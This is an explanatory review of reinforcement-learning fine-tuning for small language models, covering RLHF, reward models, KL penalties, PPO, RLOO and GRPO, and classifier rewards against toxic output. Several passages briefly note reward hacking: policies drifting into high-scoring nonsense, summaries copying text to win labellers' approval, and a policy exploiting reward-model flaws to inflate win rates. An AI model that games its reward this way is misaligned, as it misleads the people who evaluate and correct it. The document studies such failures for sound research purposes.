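# Reinforcement learning fine-tuning of small language models with automated reward signals

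## Small language models, reward signals and the human-feedback baseline

Reinforcement learning fine-tuning changes how a language model behaves after its main training. The model writes replies to a set of prompts, each reply gets a score, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring replies more likely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which OpenAI's ChatGPT made famous, the scores are based on people's comparisons of replies. Human comparisons are slow and expensive, so researchers have looked for other sources of scores, including a trained classifier, a program that checks the answer, a second language model, and the model's agreement with itself. An automated reward is a score that a program or model gives to a reply without a person scoring that reply. Researchers still disagree about how much of the human raters' work automated rewards can take over,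 and testing this on small models is cheap.

### What counts as small, and why people train such models

*What is the Role of Small Models in the LLM Era* (2024), a survey, finds no accepted threshold between small and large language models and treats smallness as relative to whatever larger model is under discussion. Most other definitions are based on hardware. Lu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Small Language Models*, covered models with 100 million to 5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network). They stopped at 5 billion because most 7-billion-parameter models still ran in the cloud in September 2024, and they expected the limit to change as devices gained memory. *Little Brains, Big Feats* (2026) gives a range of "hundreds of millions to a few billion", and *Less Is More* (2026), an account of putting a model inside a mobile app, gives a size of typically under 3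 billion. *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025) has the loosest definition, counting any model that fits on a common consumer device and answers one user fast enough to be practical. In 2025 that meant most models below 10 billion parameters. This definition suits the study of automated rewards best, since many of the experiments use models of 7 or 8 billion parameters.

Memory limits the size of the language models that phones can run. At 8-bit precision each parameter takes one byte, so a 70-billion-parameter model needs about 70 GB of memory. Mainstream phones offer 2 to 6 GB, and *Bridging the Digital Divide* (2025) puts the practical limit on model size for them at roughly 4 billion parameters.

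Cost is one reason to stay under such ceilings. According to *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI*, serving a 7-billion-parameter model is 10 to 30 times cheaper than serving one of 70 to 175 billion, and fine-tuning a small model takes only a few GPU-hours. (This is a position paper arguing for small models, so its figures come from an advocate.) Privacy is another reason, since a model on the user's own phone can work on private messages without sending them to a server (*On-device System of Compositional Multi-tasking in Large Language Models*, 2025). *Sub-Billion, Super-Frontier* (2026) cautions that running a model locally doesn't by itself guarantee privacy, because logging, disk security and telemetry still matter. The paper's tuned 360-million-parameter model also needs only modest hardware, picking out a relation between entities in a text in about 120 milliseconds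 on an ordinary processor with no graphics card.

Small models are less reliable than large ones. *Less Is More* lists how a small model can fail when asked for JSON, a rigid data format that other software reads. The model may wrap the output in stray formatting marks, translate the field names into another language, stop halfway through, or produce valid JSON with wrong values. Faults like these are a large part of why developers want to fine-tune small models.

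### What examples teach and what a score teaches

A language model is a probability distribution over text. Text enters it as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each position the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Multiplying those probabilities along a reply gives the probability of the whole reply:

π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) · π(y₂ | x, y₁) · … · π(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

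Here x is the prompt, y is the reply, y₁ to yₙ are its tokens, and π is the model. In reinforcement learning, π is called the policy, and a complete reply sampled from it during training is called a rollout. For any prompt, the model assigns probabilities to many possible replies, some helpful and some rude or wrong, and fine-tuning moves probability from some of them to others.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a language model to imitate good replies to a set of prompts. Training minimises the loss −Σ log π(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁), summed over the tokens of each example reply, which makes each token more likely given the prompt and the tokens before it. Lambert's (2026) textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* illustrates the effect with the prompt "What is the capital of France?". A pretrained model might continue with more questions about capitals, because lists of questions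 are common on the web. After SFT, it answers that the capital is Paris.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) raises the probability of an example reply, which lowers the probability of other replies because the total must stay at one, but the loss does not distinguish an insulting alternative from a dull one. A score can rank replies the model itself wrote and mark one as bad, so that training directly lowers its probability. Lambert describes the contrast as one between updates on single tokens and tuning at the level of the whole response, with negative feedback included. During SFT the model also continues from somebody else's good text, while in use it continues from its own, errors included. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, held that purely supervised training cannot correct the mistakes that arise this way.

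A reward can only be based on outputs that the policy produces. If a small model never writes a correct proof, it will never be rewarded for one. This is why supervised fine-tuning (SFT) usually comes before reinforcement learning.

### RLHF step by step

The standard recipe dates from OpenAI's 2022 InstructGPT. According to Lambert, it used about 10,000 examples for SFT, 33,000 prompts with compared replies for the reward model, and 31,000 prompts for reinforcement learning.

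After SFT, the model writes two or more replies to each prompt, and human labellers say which they prefer. Two replies labelled to show which is better form a preference pair. Labellers compare replies instead of scoring each one because people are poor at giving absolute scores. Ziegler and colleagues first tried ratings from 1 to 10, but found that good labellers used the scale in different ways and that scores drifted as the policy changed.

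The pairs then train a reward model. Its designers usually take a copy of the SFT model and replace the last layer, which gives next-token probabilities, with one that gives a single number r(x, y). To fit that number to comparisons they use the Bradley-Terry model, an older statistical model of paired contests. If c is the reply the labeller chose and d the one the labeller rejected, the model sets the probability of that choice at

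P(c beats d) = σ( r(x, c) − r(x, d) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Suppose the reward model gives c a score of 2 and d a score of 1. The difference is 1, and σ(1) = 1 / (1 + 0.368) ≈ 0.73, so the predicted probability that a labeller prefers c is about 73%. The training loss is −log P(c beats d), which is 0.31 here. If the labeller had picked d, the loss would have been 1.31, and training would have narrowed the gap between the scores and eventually reversed it. Only the difference between the scores affects the prediction, so scores of 102 and 101 also give 73%. A reward of 2 therefore has no meaning by itself, which matters when a study reports that the average reward went up.

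In the last step the policy writes new replies, the reward model scores them, and an update algorithm such as PPO turns the scores into changes in the weights. Left to maximise r alone, the policy would wander off into text that scores well and reads as nonsense. So the recipe subtracts a penalty for moving away from the starting model:

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β · log( π(y | x) / ρ(y | x) )

In this formula, ρ is a frozen copy of the model from before reinforcement learning, and β is a positive number that the developer sets. If ρ gives a reply a probability of 0.001 and the policy has raised it to 0.02, the ratio is 20 and its natural logarithm is about 3. With β at 0.1, the deduction is about 0.3. The average of this logarithm over the policy's own replies is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another. Training maximises the average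 r, minus β times this divergence.

The optimal policy under this objective has a known form, which Ziegler and colleagues use to check their results: π(y | x) is proportional to ρ(y | x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ). If two replies were equally likely under ρ and their rewards differ by 0.5, the optimal policy makes the higher-scoring reply 2.7 times as likely as the other at β = 0.5, and 148 times as likely at β = 0.1. A small β therefore turns slight differences in score into near-certainties, even when those differences come only from the reward model's errors. The formula also supports the point about proofs, because a reply with zero probability under ρ keeps zero probability whatever its reward.

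### The first experiments on GPT-2

Ziegler and colleagues at OpenAI were among the first to combine these pieces for language models. Their policy was a GPT-2 model with 774 million parameters, which is small by any of the definitions above. They fine-tuned it for two style tasks, continuing a book excerpt in a positive, happy tone or with vivid physical description, and two summarisation tasks, one on Reddit posts and one on news articles. Hired labellers picked the best of four candidate texts, and the loss was the four-way version of Bradley-Terry. Each style task used 5,000 of these comparisons, and each summarisation task used 60,000.

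Each training run then used 2 million rollouts, or 400 for every human comparison on the style tasks, and no person looked at most of them. RLHF is in this sense already largely automated. Its distinguishing feature is a reward model trained on people's preferences about the specific task.

On the style tasks, labellers preferred the tuned model to the untuned one in 88% of cases for sentiment and 86% for description. Increasing the number of comparisons from 5,000 to 20,000 brought no clear gain. Labellers judged only style, and the team relied on the KL penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic. During sentiment training, they adjusted β to hold the divergence near 10 nats (units of natural logarithm). Over a 24-token continuation, that is a change in probability of about 1.5 times per token, so a fairly small shift was enough.

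Labellers preferred the tuned model's summaries to the human-written reference summaries 96% of the time on Reddit posts and 84% on news. But they liked a trivial baseline, the first three sentences of the text, even more. The tuned model copied whole sentences 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% on news. The team's instructions penalised inaccuracy but not copying, and the team suspected that some labellers checked for copying as a quick way to confirm that a summary was accurate. Human feedback, the baseline for automated reward signals, was also noisy. Two of the authors, trying to be consistent, picked the same best text out of four only about 60% of the time, against 25% for random choice.

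One of their experiments bears directly on replacing human labellers. The team trained a classifier to tell positive Amazon reviews from negative ones and used its output, the log odds that a text is positive, in place of human judgement. In a test with a 124-million-parameter model, a simulated labeller always chose the continuation with the higher classifier score. A reward model trained on 20,000 to 60,000 of these choices worked nearly as well as the classifier's own score. People then compared a policy trained on the classifier with one trained on 5,000 real human comparisons, and preferred the one trained on human comparisons in 77% of cases.

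That gap probably has two causes. First, the review classifier was poorly matched to the task. Praise for a product differs from happiness in a story, and the classifier had no information about the sexually explicit or offensive text that labellers were told to reject. Second, the comparison was biased towards the winning policy because the judges came from the same pool of labellers whose choices had trained it, a set-up the team itself called "perilous". The result shows that one borrowed classifier did worse than labels made for the task, but not how a better-matched score would have done.

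### Four sources of automated reward

The Amazon classifier relied on older labels that people had made for another purpose. For every kind of automated reward, it is worth asking where human judgment enters.

| Source of the reward | How it scores a rollout | Where human labels enter |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier | A trained model estimates whether the text has some property, such as positive tone or toxicity | In the classifier's training data |
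| Check | A fixed program compares the answer with a reference or runs a test | In the reference answers or tests, when people write them |
| AI judge | A language model follows a prompt to score or compare replies | In the judge's own earlier training; people may also write its criteria |
| The model's own agreement | The policy answers the same prompt several times, and answers matching the majority score higher | Nowhere in the score; only in the policy's earlier training |

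A reward from a check is also called a verifiable reward. Lambert traces the term to Tülu 3, an open training recipe from 2024 that ended with a short reinforcement learning stage on about 10,000 prompts, and credits the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 with making the approach popular. When small models write JSON, a short program can catch stray marks, translated field names and replies that break off. But it will accept valid JSON with a wrong value inside unless somebody has supplied the right value to compare.

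An AI judge can score rollouts directly or label preference pairs for a reward model. In the second case, the rest of the RLHF pipeline stays the same. Both are forms of reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). Much of RLAIF's appeal is its lower cost. Lambert recalls that open research groups could not afford human preference data, which cost $100,000 to $1 million.

A script can also generate preference pairs. In *Towards Robust Reinforcement Learning for Small-Scale Language Model Agents*, Haque, Islam and Karray (2026) ran the full sequence of SFT, Bradley-Terry reward model and KL-penalised PPO on five models of 70 to 410 million parameters without human comparisons. They used a passage from an existing text as the preferred reply and created the rejected one by cutting the passage off halfway, shuffling its sentences, or replacing it with a passage from a different example.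 This costs almost nothing and yields as many pairs as there are texts. However, the reward model is trained only on these three kinds of damage, so once a policy stops making such errors, its replies will differ in ways the pairs never covered.

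## How a reward score changes a small model, and where training breaks

A reward is one number for a whole reply, and training has to turn it into a small change in each of the model's weights. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the loss is a smooth function of the weights, so its gradient shows how to change each weight to reduce it. A reward score, such as the 0 or 1 from a program that checks an answer, can't be differentiated with respect to the weights. Policy-gradient methods instead differentiate the probability of the reply, and the score only sets how far to raise or lower that probability.

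### From a score to a change in the weights

Let θ stand for the model's weights. The aim is to maximise the average reward over all the replies the policy could give to a prompt x:

J(θ) = Σ π(y | x) · r(x, y), summed over every possible reply y

Changing the weights changes π but not r, so the gradient of J is Σ ∇π(y | x) · r(x, y). The gradient, written ∇, is the vector of derivatives with respect to every weight, and it points in the direction of steepest increase. No computer can add up this sum, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁴ replies of just 20 tokens.

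Sampling gets around this. The derivative of log π is ∇π / π, so ∇π equals π · ∇log π. Belomestny, Gasnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning*, call this the log-derivative trick and count it among the field's basic tools. Substituting it gives

∇J = Σ π(y | x) · r(x, y) · ∇log π(y | x)

This is an average over replies, weighted by how likely the policy is to write them, so a batch of rollouts can estimate it. The trainer samples N rollouts, scores them, and computes

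∇J ≈ (1/N) · Σ rᵢ · ∇log π(yᵢ | x)

This estimator is called REINFORCE, and according to *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026), its expected value underlies most reinforcement learning algorithms. The log-probability of a reply is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so the same weight rᵢ applies to every token. If a good reply contains one clumsy sentence, the update makes that sentence more likely too.

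Suppose three tokens could come next, with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, and the policy samples the 20% one. The network computes a raw number (a logit) for each token before converting them to probabilities. The gradient of the sampled token's log-probability is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 for its own logit, and −0.5 and −0.3 for the other two. Updating the logits directly with a step size of 0.1 raises the sampled token's probability from 20% to 22.0% if the weight is +1, and lowers it to 18.1% if the weight is −1. In a real model, the step changes the parameters that produce the logits, so it also shifts probabilities in other contexts.

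Raw rewards make poor weights, though. Scores from a Bradley-Terry reward model have no fixed zero, so every reply to a prompt might score between 101 and 102, and the formula then pushes up whatever the policy samples. Better replies get a slightly bigger push, which would be enough with unlimited samples, but with eight the difference is mostly lost in noise. Trainers therefore subtract a baseline b from the reward r, and the difference r − b is the advantage. With b at 101.5, a score of 102 gives +0.5 and a score of 101 gives −0.5. The subtraction doesn't change the average gradient as long as b doesn't depend on the sampled reply, because Σ π · ∇log π = ∇Σ π, which is zero since the probabilities always add up to one. PPO, RLOO and GRPO differ mainly in how they get b.

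### PPO: a learned baseline and a limit on each step

Proximal policy optimization (PPO) gets its baseline from a second network. This value model, or critic, reads the prompt and the reply so far and predicts the final reward. If its prediction drops from 0.5 to 0.2 after a token, the drop counts against that token, so PPO can treat the tokens of one reply differently. Let Vₜ be the prediction before token t, and let δₜ = Vₜ₊₁ − Vₜ, with the actual reward in place of the prediction after the last token. The usual formula for the advantage is then

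Aₜ = δₜ + λ · δₜ₊₁ + λ² · δₜ₊₂ + …

This equals the final reward minus Vₜ when λ = 1 and includes only the immediate change when λ = 0. Haque and colleagues used λ = 0.95 in their PPO runs.

PPO also limits how far the policy can move on one batch. Writing rollouts is slow, so PPO uses each batch for several updates, and after the first update the policy is no longer the one that wrote the text. To correct for this, it computes a ratio for each token, wₜ, which is the token's probability under the current policy divided by its probability when the policy sampled it. It then maximises

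min( wₜ · Aₜ , clip(wₜ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · Aₜ )

With ε at 0.2, the objective stops pushing up the probability of a token with a positive advantage once it has risen by 20%, and stops pushing down the probability of a token with a negative advantage once it has fallen by 20%. Taking the minimum matters when a token's probability has moved the wrong way. If the ratio for a token with a positive advantage has fallen to 0.7, the unclipped term is smaller, so the full gradient still pushes the probability back up.

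The value model can take a lot of memory. A common training set-up needs 16 bytes per parameter: 2 for the weight, 2 for its gradient, and 12 for a full-precision copy of the weight and the optimizer's two running averages. A policy with 1.5 billion parameters therefore takes 24 GB. The frozen reference copy for the KL penalty and a reward model of the same size take 3 GB each. A separate value model of that size adds 24 GB, for a total of 54 GB before counting the memory for processing text. Developers can save most of the value model's 24 GB by attaching the value prediction to the policy as an extra output layer, as Haque and colleagues did.

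### RLOO and GRPO: the other rollouts as the baseline

The cheaper alternative is to sample several rollouts for the same prompt and compare them with each other. REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) samples G rollouts and sets the baseline for each at the mean reward of the other G − 1:

Aᵢ = rᵢ − (sum of the other rewards) / (G − 1)

Leaving out the rollout's own reward keeps the baseline independent of it, which the argument about the average gradient requires. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) uses the mean of the whole group and divides by the group's standard deviation s:

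Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean) / s

If five rollouts for a prompt score 0, 0, 0.4, 0.5 and 0, their mean is 0.9 / 5 = 0.18. The deviations from the mean are −0.18 for each zero, 0.22 for the 0.4 and 0.32 for the 0.5. The squared deviations average 0.0496, so the standard deviation is √0.0496 ≈ 0.223. GRPO divides each deviation by 0.223 to get that rollout's advantage.

| Rollout | Reward | Mean of the other four | RLOO advantage | GRPO advantage |
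|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.225 | −0.225 | −0.81 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.225 | −0.225 | −0.81 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0.125 | 0.275 | 0.99 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.100 | 0.400 | 1.44 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.225 | −0.225 | −0.81 |

GRPO puts these numbers into PPO's clipped formula, using the same advantage for every token in a reply. Rollouts 3 and 4 become more likely, although neither scored above half marks, because both did better than the rest of the group. *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization* (He, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a version in which the update also averages over the tokens of each reply, so each token in a 1,000-token reply counts a tenth as much as each token in a 100-token one.

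Neither method needs a value model, which reduces the total in the memory example from 54 GB to 30 GB. The total falls to 24 GB if a short program does the scoring and the developer drops the KL penalty. Ghosh, Bhargava and colleagues (2026), in *GRPO Training Dynamics for Small Language Models*, say this saving is why GRPO suits limited hardware.

The drawback is more sampling per prompt. With a budget of 64 rollouts, a trainer can use 64 prompts once each or 8 prompts eight times each. *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (2026) compared the two approaches at a fixed budget and found that eight rollouts per prompt consistently gave a noisier gradient, because the batch covers fewer prompts. PPO can work with one rollout per prompt because its value model provides the baseline.

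A reward model's scores always contain some error, and GRPO can turn a meaningless difference between scores into a large advantage because it divides by the standard deviation. If four rollouts score 0.50 and the fifth scores 0.51, the standard deviation is 0.004 and the fifth gets an advantage of 2, which is more than the best reply got in the worked example. RLOO would give it an advantage of 0.01.

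With right-or-wrong rewards, dividing by s changes how much hard prompts count. When one rollout in eight is right, it gets an advantage of 2.65 and the seven wrong ones get −0.38 each. When four in eight are right, the advantages are 1 and −1. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) measured the multiplier 1/s in training and found it about 17% larger on hard prompts than on easy ones. But *Learning as Reasoning Unfolds* (2026) proves that, for this kind of reward, the total push is still largest for prompts the model gets right half the time. In the two groups of eight, the sizes of the advantages add up to 5.3 with one success and 8 with four. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* proposes dividing by the mean reward instead, which raises the total for the group with one success to 14 and leaves the other at 8. It reports better results than GRPO and RLOO in every setting tested.

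### When every rollout scores the same

If all five rollouts in the worked example had scored 0, every score would equal the mean, so every advantage would be zero under both GRPO and RLOO and the reward would contribute nothing to the gradient. The same happens if all five are right. A KL penalty, if used, still contributes to the gradient. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) collected 190 maths problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter model solved in either all or none of 512 attempts. In training on those problems alone, the KL term dominated the update, so most of the compute went into keeping the policy near its starting point.

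Small models often produce groups in which every rollout earns the same reward. When training on 500 maths problems of middling difficulty, with eight rollouts per problem, He and colleagues found that such groups made up 45% of the total for a model of 0.5 billion parameters, 37% at 3 billion and 28% at 14 billion. For a 1.5-billion-parameter model specialised in maths, the share was 40%, with every answer wrong in 25% of all groups and every answer right in 15%.

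A trainer can skip groups whose replies are all wrong or all right, but the model has already spent time writing them. On a 7-billion-parameter model, skipping them left 62% of the replies for training. Replacing them with replies to fresh prompts, as the 2025 training recipe DAPO does, required 1.8 times as much sampling. He et al. instead add invented rewards to each group when computing the mean and standard deviation. An all-wrong group then has a mean slightly above zero, so every reply in it gets a negative advantage, while every reply in an all-right group gets a positive one. This raised the 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, from 58.6% with plain GRPO to 67.2%.

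Their own results give some reason for caution about that gain. On GSM8K, which consists of school-level word problems, the same model scored 80.2% before any reinforcement learning, 49.8% after plain GRPO and 59.3% after the modified version. All six models they trained scored lower on GSM8K after plain GRPO than before. Either training on 500 harder problems made the models worse at simpler arithmetic, or the models were prompted differently in the tests before and after training. Both possibilities weaken the case that the method made the models better at maths in general.

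A model that never succeeds is harder to train. Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, tested a 1.5-billion-parameter model on a star-shaped network with ten branches of ten nodes each. The model was given a list of connections and had to write out the path from the centre to a named end point. It never succeeded before training, and its success rate stayed at zero under all four training methods. One method was a plain variant of GRPO, and the others had features meant to help when success is rare, such as credit for useful intermediate steps. But a step can be measured as useful only if some continuation from it succeeds, and none did. All four methods worked on a smaller version with three branches of three nodes each, where the model began with about 20% success.

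The plain method learned the hard puzzle when half the training examples were an easier version with five branches of five nodes. It learned both versions. With two other easier versions, the model solved the easy half of the data and none of the hard half. When the easier networks had two branches, it learned to try two branches and then answer, which fails on the hard puzzle, which has ten. When the paths had only two nodes, it learned to look up the answer in the list without searching.

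Equal rewards within a group don't explain every failure to learn a prompt. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* tracked 156 prompts on which training made little progress. All of them produced some usable groups, and 35 improved slowly despite producing at least as many as the average learnable prompt.

### PPO on models of 70 to 410 million parameters

Haque and colleagues trained five far smaller models: three Pythia models (70, 160 and 410 million parameters) and two SmolLM2 models (135 and 360 million). They trained each model on three datasets, making fifteen configurations. The datasets were TinyStories (simple children's stories), news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, and Wikipedia articles from Wikitext-103. Each configuration used 10,000 examples for SFT, the artificially damaged texts for the reward model, and 250 steps of PPO with 32 rollouts per step. All the training took about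 16 GPU-hours on two workstation cards. Three faults stopped ordinary PPO from working, and two of them were unrelated to the reward.

One fault was in the adapters. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the model's weight matrices and trains a small correction to each of them:

W′ = W + (α / k) · B · A

Here W is the frozen matrix, A and B are thin matrices, k is their rank (8 to 32 in this study) and α is a scaling constant. For a matrix of 1,024 by 1,024 numbers, a rank of 32 means training about 65,500 numbers instead of 1.05 million, so gradients and optimizer data take very little memory. With some versions of two widely used open-source libraries, the software silently marked the adapter from SFT as non-trainable when PPO began. The policy kept writing rollouts and the program kept computing a loss, but no weights changed. The fix is to merge the SFT correction permanently into W and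 attach a new adapter. B · A is zero in the new adapter, so the policy starts out identical to the SFT model, and the merged weights can also serve as the reference for the KL penalty. Some of PPO's poor reputation on small models may come from runs with this fault, although the study doesn't show that.

Low numerical precision caused another failure. Many trainers store numbers in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that keeps only two or three significant digits, so the values it can represent between 64 and 128 are 0.5 apart. PPO's ratio depends on the difference between two log-probabilities. If these are −100.2 and −100.3, bfloat16 rounds them to −100.0 and −100.5, and the ratio becomes 1.65 instead of 1.11, far above the clipping limit of 1.2. In models under 200 million parameters, Haque and colleagues saw ratios above a million within the first few steps. A ratio that large requires the log-probabilities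 to differ by about 14, so the rounding errors presumably built up across layers or tokens. Switching every PPO calculation to 32-bit numbers removed the problem. This doubles the memory per number, but the weights of a 410-million-parameter model still take only about 1.6 GB.

In the remaining failure, a few extreme rewards drove the policy into incoherent text. Haque and colleagues rescale the rewards in each batch to a standard spread and clip them at three standard deviations. They skip any small batch whose average ratio exceeds 5, and they save the weights before each step so the program can restore them if any value becomes infinite or undefined. Restoring the weights only helps with numerical breakdown. A policy that drifts into fluent nonsense still has finite weights, so the reward limits and the KL penalty have to prevent that drift.

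There is little evidence for each fix separately, because the team tested removing them only on the 70-million-parameter model with TinyStories. The standard set-up changed nothing in the model, and a version with the adapter unfrozen by hand but no reference model crashed on its first small batch. The full system finished all 250 steps, which shows that the fixes together let training run to the end on this model, although its reward fell slightly.

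### Does PPO need a fluent model first?

For each configuration, the table gives the SFT model's perplexity and the change in average reward after PPO. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 20 means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. An asterisk marks reward changes that were statistically significant over 200 test prompts.

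| Model | TinyStories | CNN/DailyMail | Wikitext-103 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 70 million | 51.4; −0.08 | 70.3; −0.19 | 115.1; −0.06 |
| Pythia, 160 million | 13.5; +0.24 | 29.4; −0.20 | 53.5; +0.04 |
| Pythia, 410 million | 6.5; +1.36* | 16.2; −0.26 | 25.4; −1.04* |
| SmolLM2, 135 million | 7.0; +0.23 | 18.8; −0.19 | 24.4; +0.02 |
| SmolLM2, 360 million | 5.3; +0.72* | 12.7; 0.00 | 16.7; +0.27* |

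Three of the fifteen configurations improved significantly and one got significantly worse. After the usual correction for fifteen comparisons, the gain on Wikitext-103 (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.50) would no longer be significant. The intervals also cover only the variation between prompts. Each configuration was trained once, and a second run might have given a different result.

Haque and colleagues conclude that PPO helps small models only when the SFT model is fluent, with a perplexity below about 20, and the reward signal is informative. All five gains above 0.2 came from SFT models with a perplexity below 20. The reasoning is also plausible, since a weak model's rollouts are unlike anything the reward model saw in training, so the reward model's scores for them are close to noise.

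The kind of text predicts success nearly as well as perplexity does. Four of the five gains are on TinyStories, and none of the five models improved on news, including one with a perplexity of 12.7. A weak reward signal on news could explain those failures, but testing this requires measuring the signal's quality separately from whether the models improved. The team also derived the threshold from the same fifteen results that support it. Perplexity depends on how a model splits text into tokens, which the two model families do differently, so a perplexity of 20 is not quite the same standard for both. The rule is a sensible reason to improve SFT before trying PPO, but nobody has yet tested it on new models.

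A bigger weakness is that the study calculates its win rates, such as 59.9% for the 410-million-parameter model on TinyStories, from the reward model's scores rather than by comparing texts. A formula uses the average and spread of those scores before and after PPO to estimate how often a score from after training would be higher than one from before. Because PPO trained the policy to raise those same scores, a policy that had found a flaw in the reward model would also get a high win rate.

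On Wikitext-103, the 360-million-parameter model's reward rose significantly, while its word overlap with the reference texts fell by about a third, from 0.206 to 0.141, and its vocabulary became more varied. The model may have found other good ways to continue an article, or it may have drifted off topic. Only readers could determine which, and Haque and colleagues say that a full evaluation would need human preference studies.

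### Whether a plain recipe is enough

These experiments were very short by the standards of reasoning models. Each PPO configuration ran on 8,000 rollouts, while *JustRL* (He, Qu and colleagues, 2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on about 9 million. Companies have mostly built small reasoning models by distillation. Reinforcement learning at this size had a reputation for instability, which led researchers to add training stages, changing schedules and length penalties. *JustRL* tested how far GRPO would get without these additions.

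Their recipe used eight rollouts per problem, 256 problems per step, a rule that marked each answer right or wrong, and fixed settings throughout. It had no KL penalty and did not filter out easy or impossible problems. Its one refinement was a looser upper clipping limit, 1.28 instead of 1.2, which lets unlikely tokens gain probability faster. Over 4,380 steps, one model's average on nine maths benchmarks rose from 37.7% to 54.9%. ProRL-V2, a nine-stage method that started from the same model, reached 53.1%. With the same settings, another 1.5-billion-parameter model rose from 56.7% to 64.3%, compared with 63.8% for a rival method.

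The team's claim to have used half the compute is less secure, because it assumes that the rival methods threw away half their rollouts as too easy or too hard. Without that assumption, the methods used about the same compute, as the team more or less concedes. Equal results with equal compute would still be a good argument for the simpler method. Even so, training each model took 32 data-centre GPUs about 15 days, or some 11,500 GPU-hours.

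Two attempts to improve the recipe made it worse. On AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems, the plain version scored about 55%. Adding a penalty for very long answers lowered the score to 50%, and switching to a more forgiving answer checker as well lowered it to 45%. Both changes made the policy's choice of tokens much less varied, so it probably settled on one way of answering too early. The penalty was also unnecessary, since without it the average answer still shrank from around 8,000 tokens to between 4,000 and 5,000.

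It is a little surprising that this worked without any treatment for groups with equal rewards, but batch size may explain it. In the advantage-collapse study, each step used eight problems, so losing 40% of them left about five. A step in *JustRL* used 256, so more than a hundred would remain even if half gave no signal. The starting models also matter. Both had already learned long-form reasoning by distillation from larger models, and the weaker one solved 30% of AIME 2024 problems before training began. The results show that a plain recipe is enough for maths at this size, given a capable starting model and a lot of compute. *JustRL* makes no claim beyond maths and 1.5 billion parameters, and says it is unclear which part of the recipe is responsible.

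Results from 2026 on smaller budgets are more mixed. Ghosh and colleagues ran GRPO with LoRA on models of 1.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters, using one machine with eight GPUs. After training on school-level maths, the models beat their starting points in 58 of 72 comparisons on other maths tests. They did so in only 28 of 72 after training on multiple-choice science questions, and in 17 of 36 after training on programming. Multiple-choice science depends heavily on knowing facts, and rewarding the right letter can't teach a model facts it lacks.

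The 1.5-billion-parameter model did best with groups of 16 rollouts, while the larger models often did as well or better with groups of 4. On GSM-Plus, a harder variant of the school problems, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 40% with groups of 4 and 31% with groups of 16. A weaker model needs more attempts before a group contains both right and wrong answers, so the smallest models may need the most sampling.

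The placement of LoRA adapters also affected the results. Training on programming lowered the 4-billion-parameter model's score on APPS, a set of coding problems, from 8.8% to 6.3%. When Ghosh and colleagues repeated the training with adapters in only the first two and last two layers, the model scored 10.1%. With fewer parameters to change, training could overwrite less of what the model had already learned. Only the 6.3% is an average over several runs, so the size of the recovery is uncertain.

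Reinforcement learning can also be a short last step. *Typhoon OCR 2* (2026) describes models of 2 billion and 0.8 billion parameters that read text from images of Thai documents. SFT of the larger model took about 81 hours on four GPUs. GRPO with a LoRA adapter then took 5.6 hours on four GPUs, two of which were used only to generate rollouts.

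## Classifier rewards that suppress unwanted outputs

PPO, RLOO and GRPO all need a number for each rollout, and a text classifier is a simple way to produce one. For some unwanted properties a good classifier already exists. Websites, for example, use them to find toxic comments, meaning insults, threats and obscenity. The classifier reads a reply and returns the probability p that it has the unwanted property, and the reward is

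r(y) = 1 − p(unwanted | y)

A reply with a toxicity score of 0.9 gets a reward of 0.1, and a harmless one gets a reward close to 1. The method needs no reference answer, so it works on open-ended text that a fixed check can't grade.

### How far the reward can push a reply down

The KL penalty limits how rare an unwanted reply can become. For one prompt, the penalised objective from the RLHF recipe is

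Σ π(y) · r(y) − β · Σ π(y) · log( π(y) / ρ(y) )

Moving r inside the logarithm turns this into −β · Σ π(y) · log( π(y) / [ρ(y) · exp(r(y)/β)] ). The expression in square brackets becomes a probability distribution, π\*, once it is divided by its total over all replies, Z. The objective then equals β · log Z minus β times the KL divergence between π and π\*. Z doesn't depend on the policy, and a KL divergence is zero when two distributions match and positive otherwise, so the best policy has the form already given for RLHF:

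π\*(y) = ρ(y) · exp( r(y) / β ) / Z

Suppose the starting model gives an unwanted reply 10% of the time, and the reward is 0 for that reply and 1 for all others. At β = 1, the unwanted reply has a weight of 0.1 and the others have a combined weight of 0.9 × 2.718 = 2.446, so the unwanted share is 0.1 / 2.546, or 3.9%. At β = 0.2, the others' weight is 0.9 × e⁵ = 133.6 and the unwanted share is 0.075%.

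| β | Unwanted share of replies | Chance of at least one in 20 replies |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 10% | 88% |
| 1 | 3.9% | 55% |
| 0.5 | 1.5% | 26% |
| 0.2 | 0.075% | 1.5% |
| 0.1 | 0.0005% | 0.01% |

The share of unwanted replies never reaches zero, because an exponential is always positive. At β = 0.2, about 750 of every million replies would still be unwanted.

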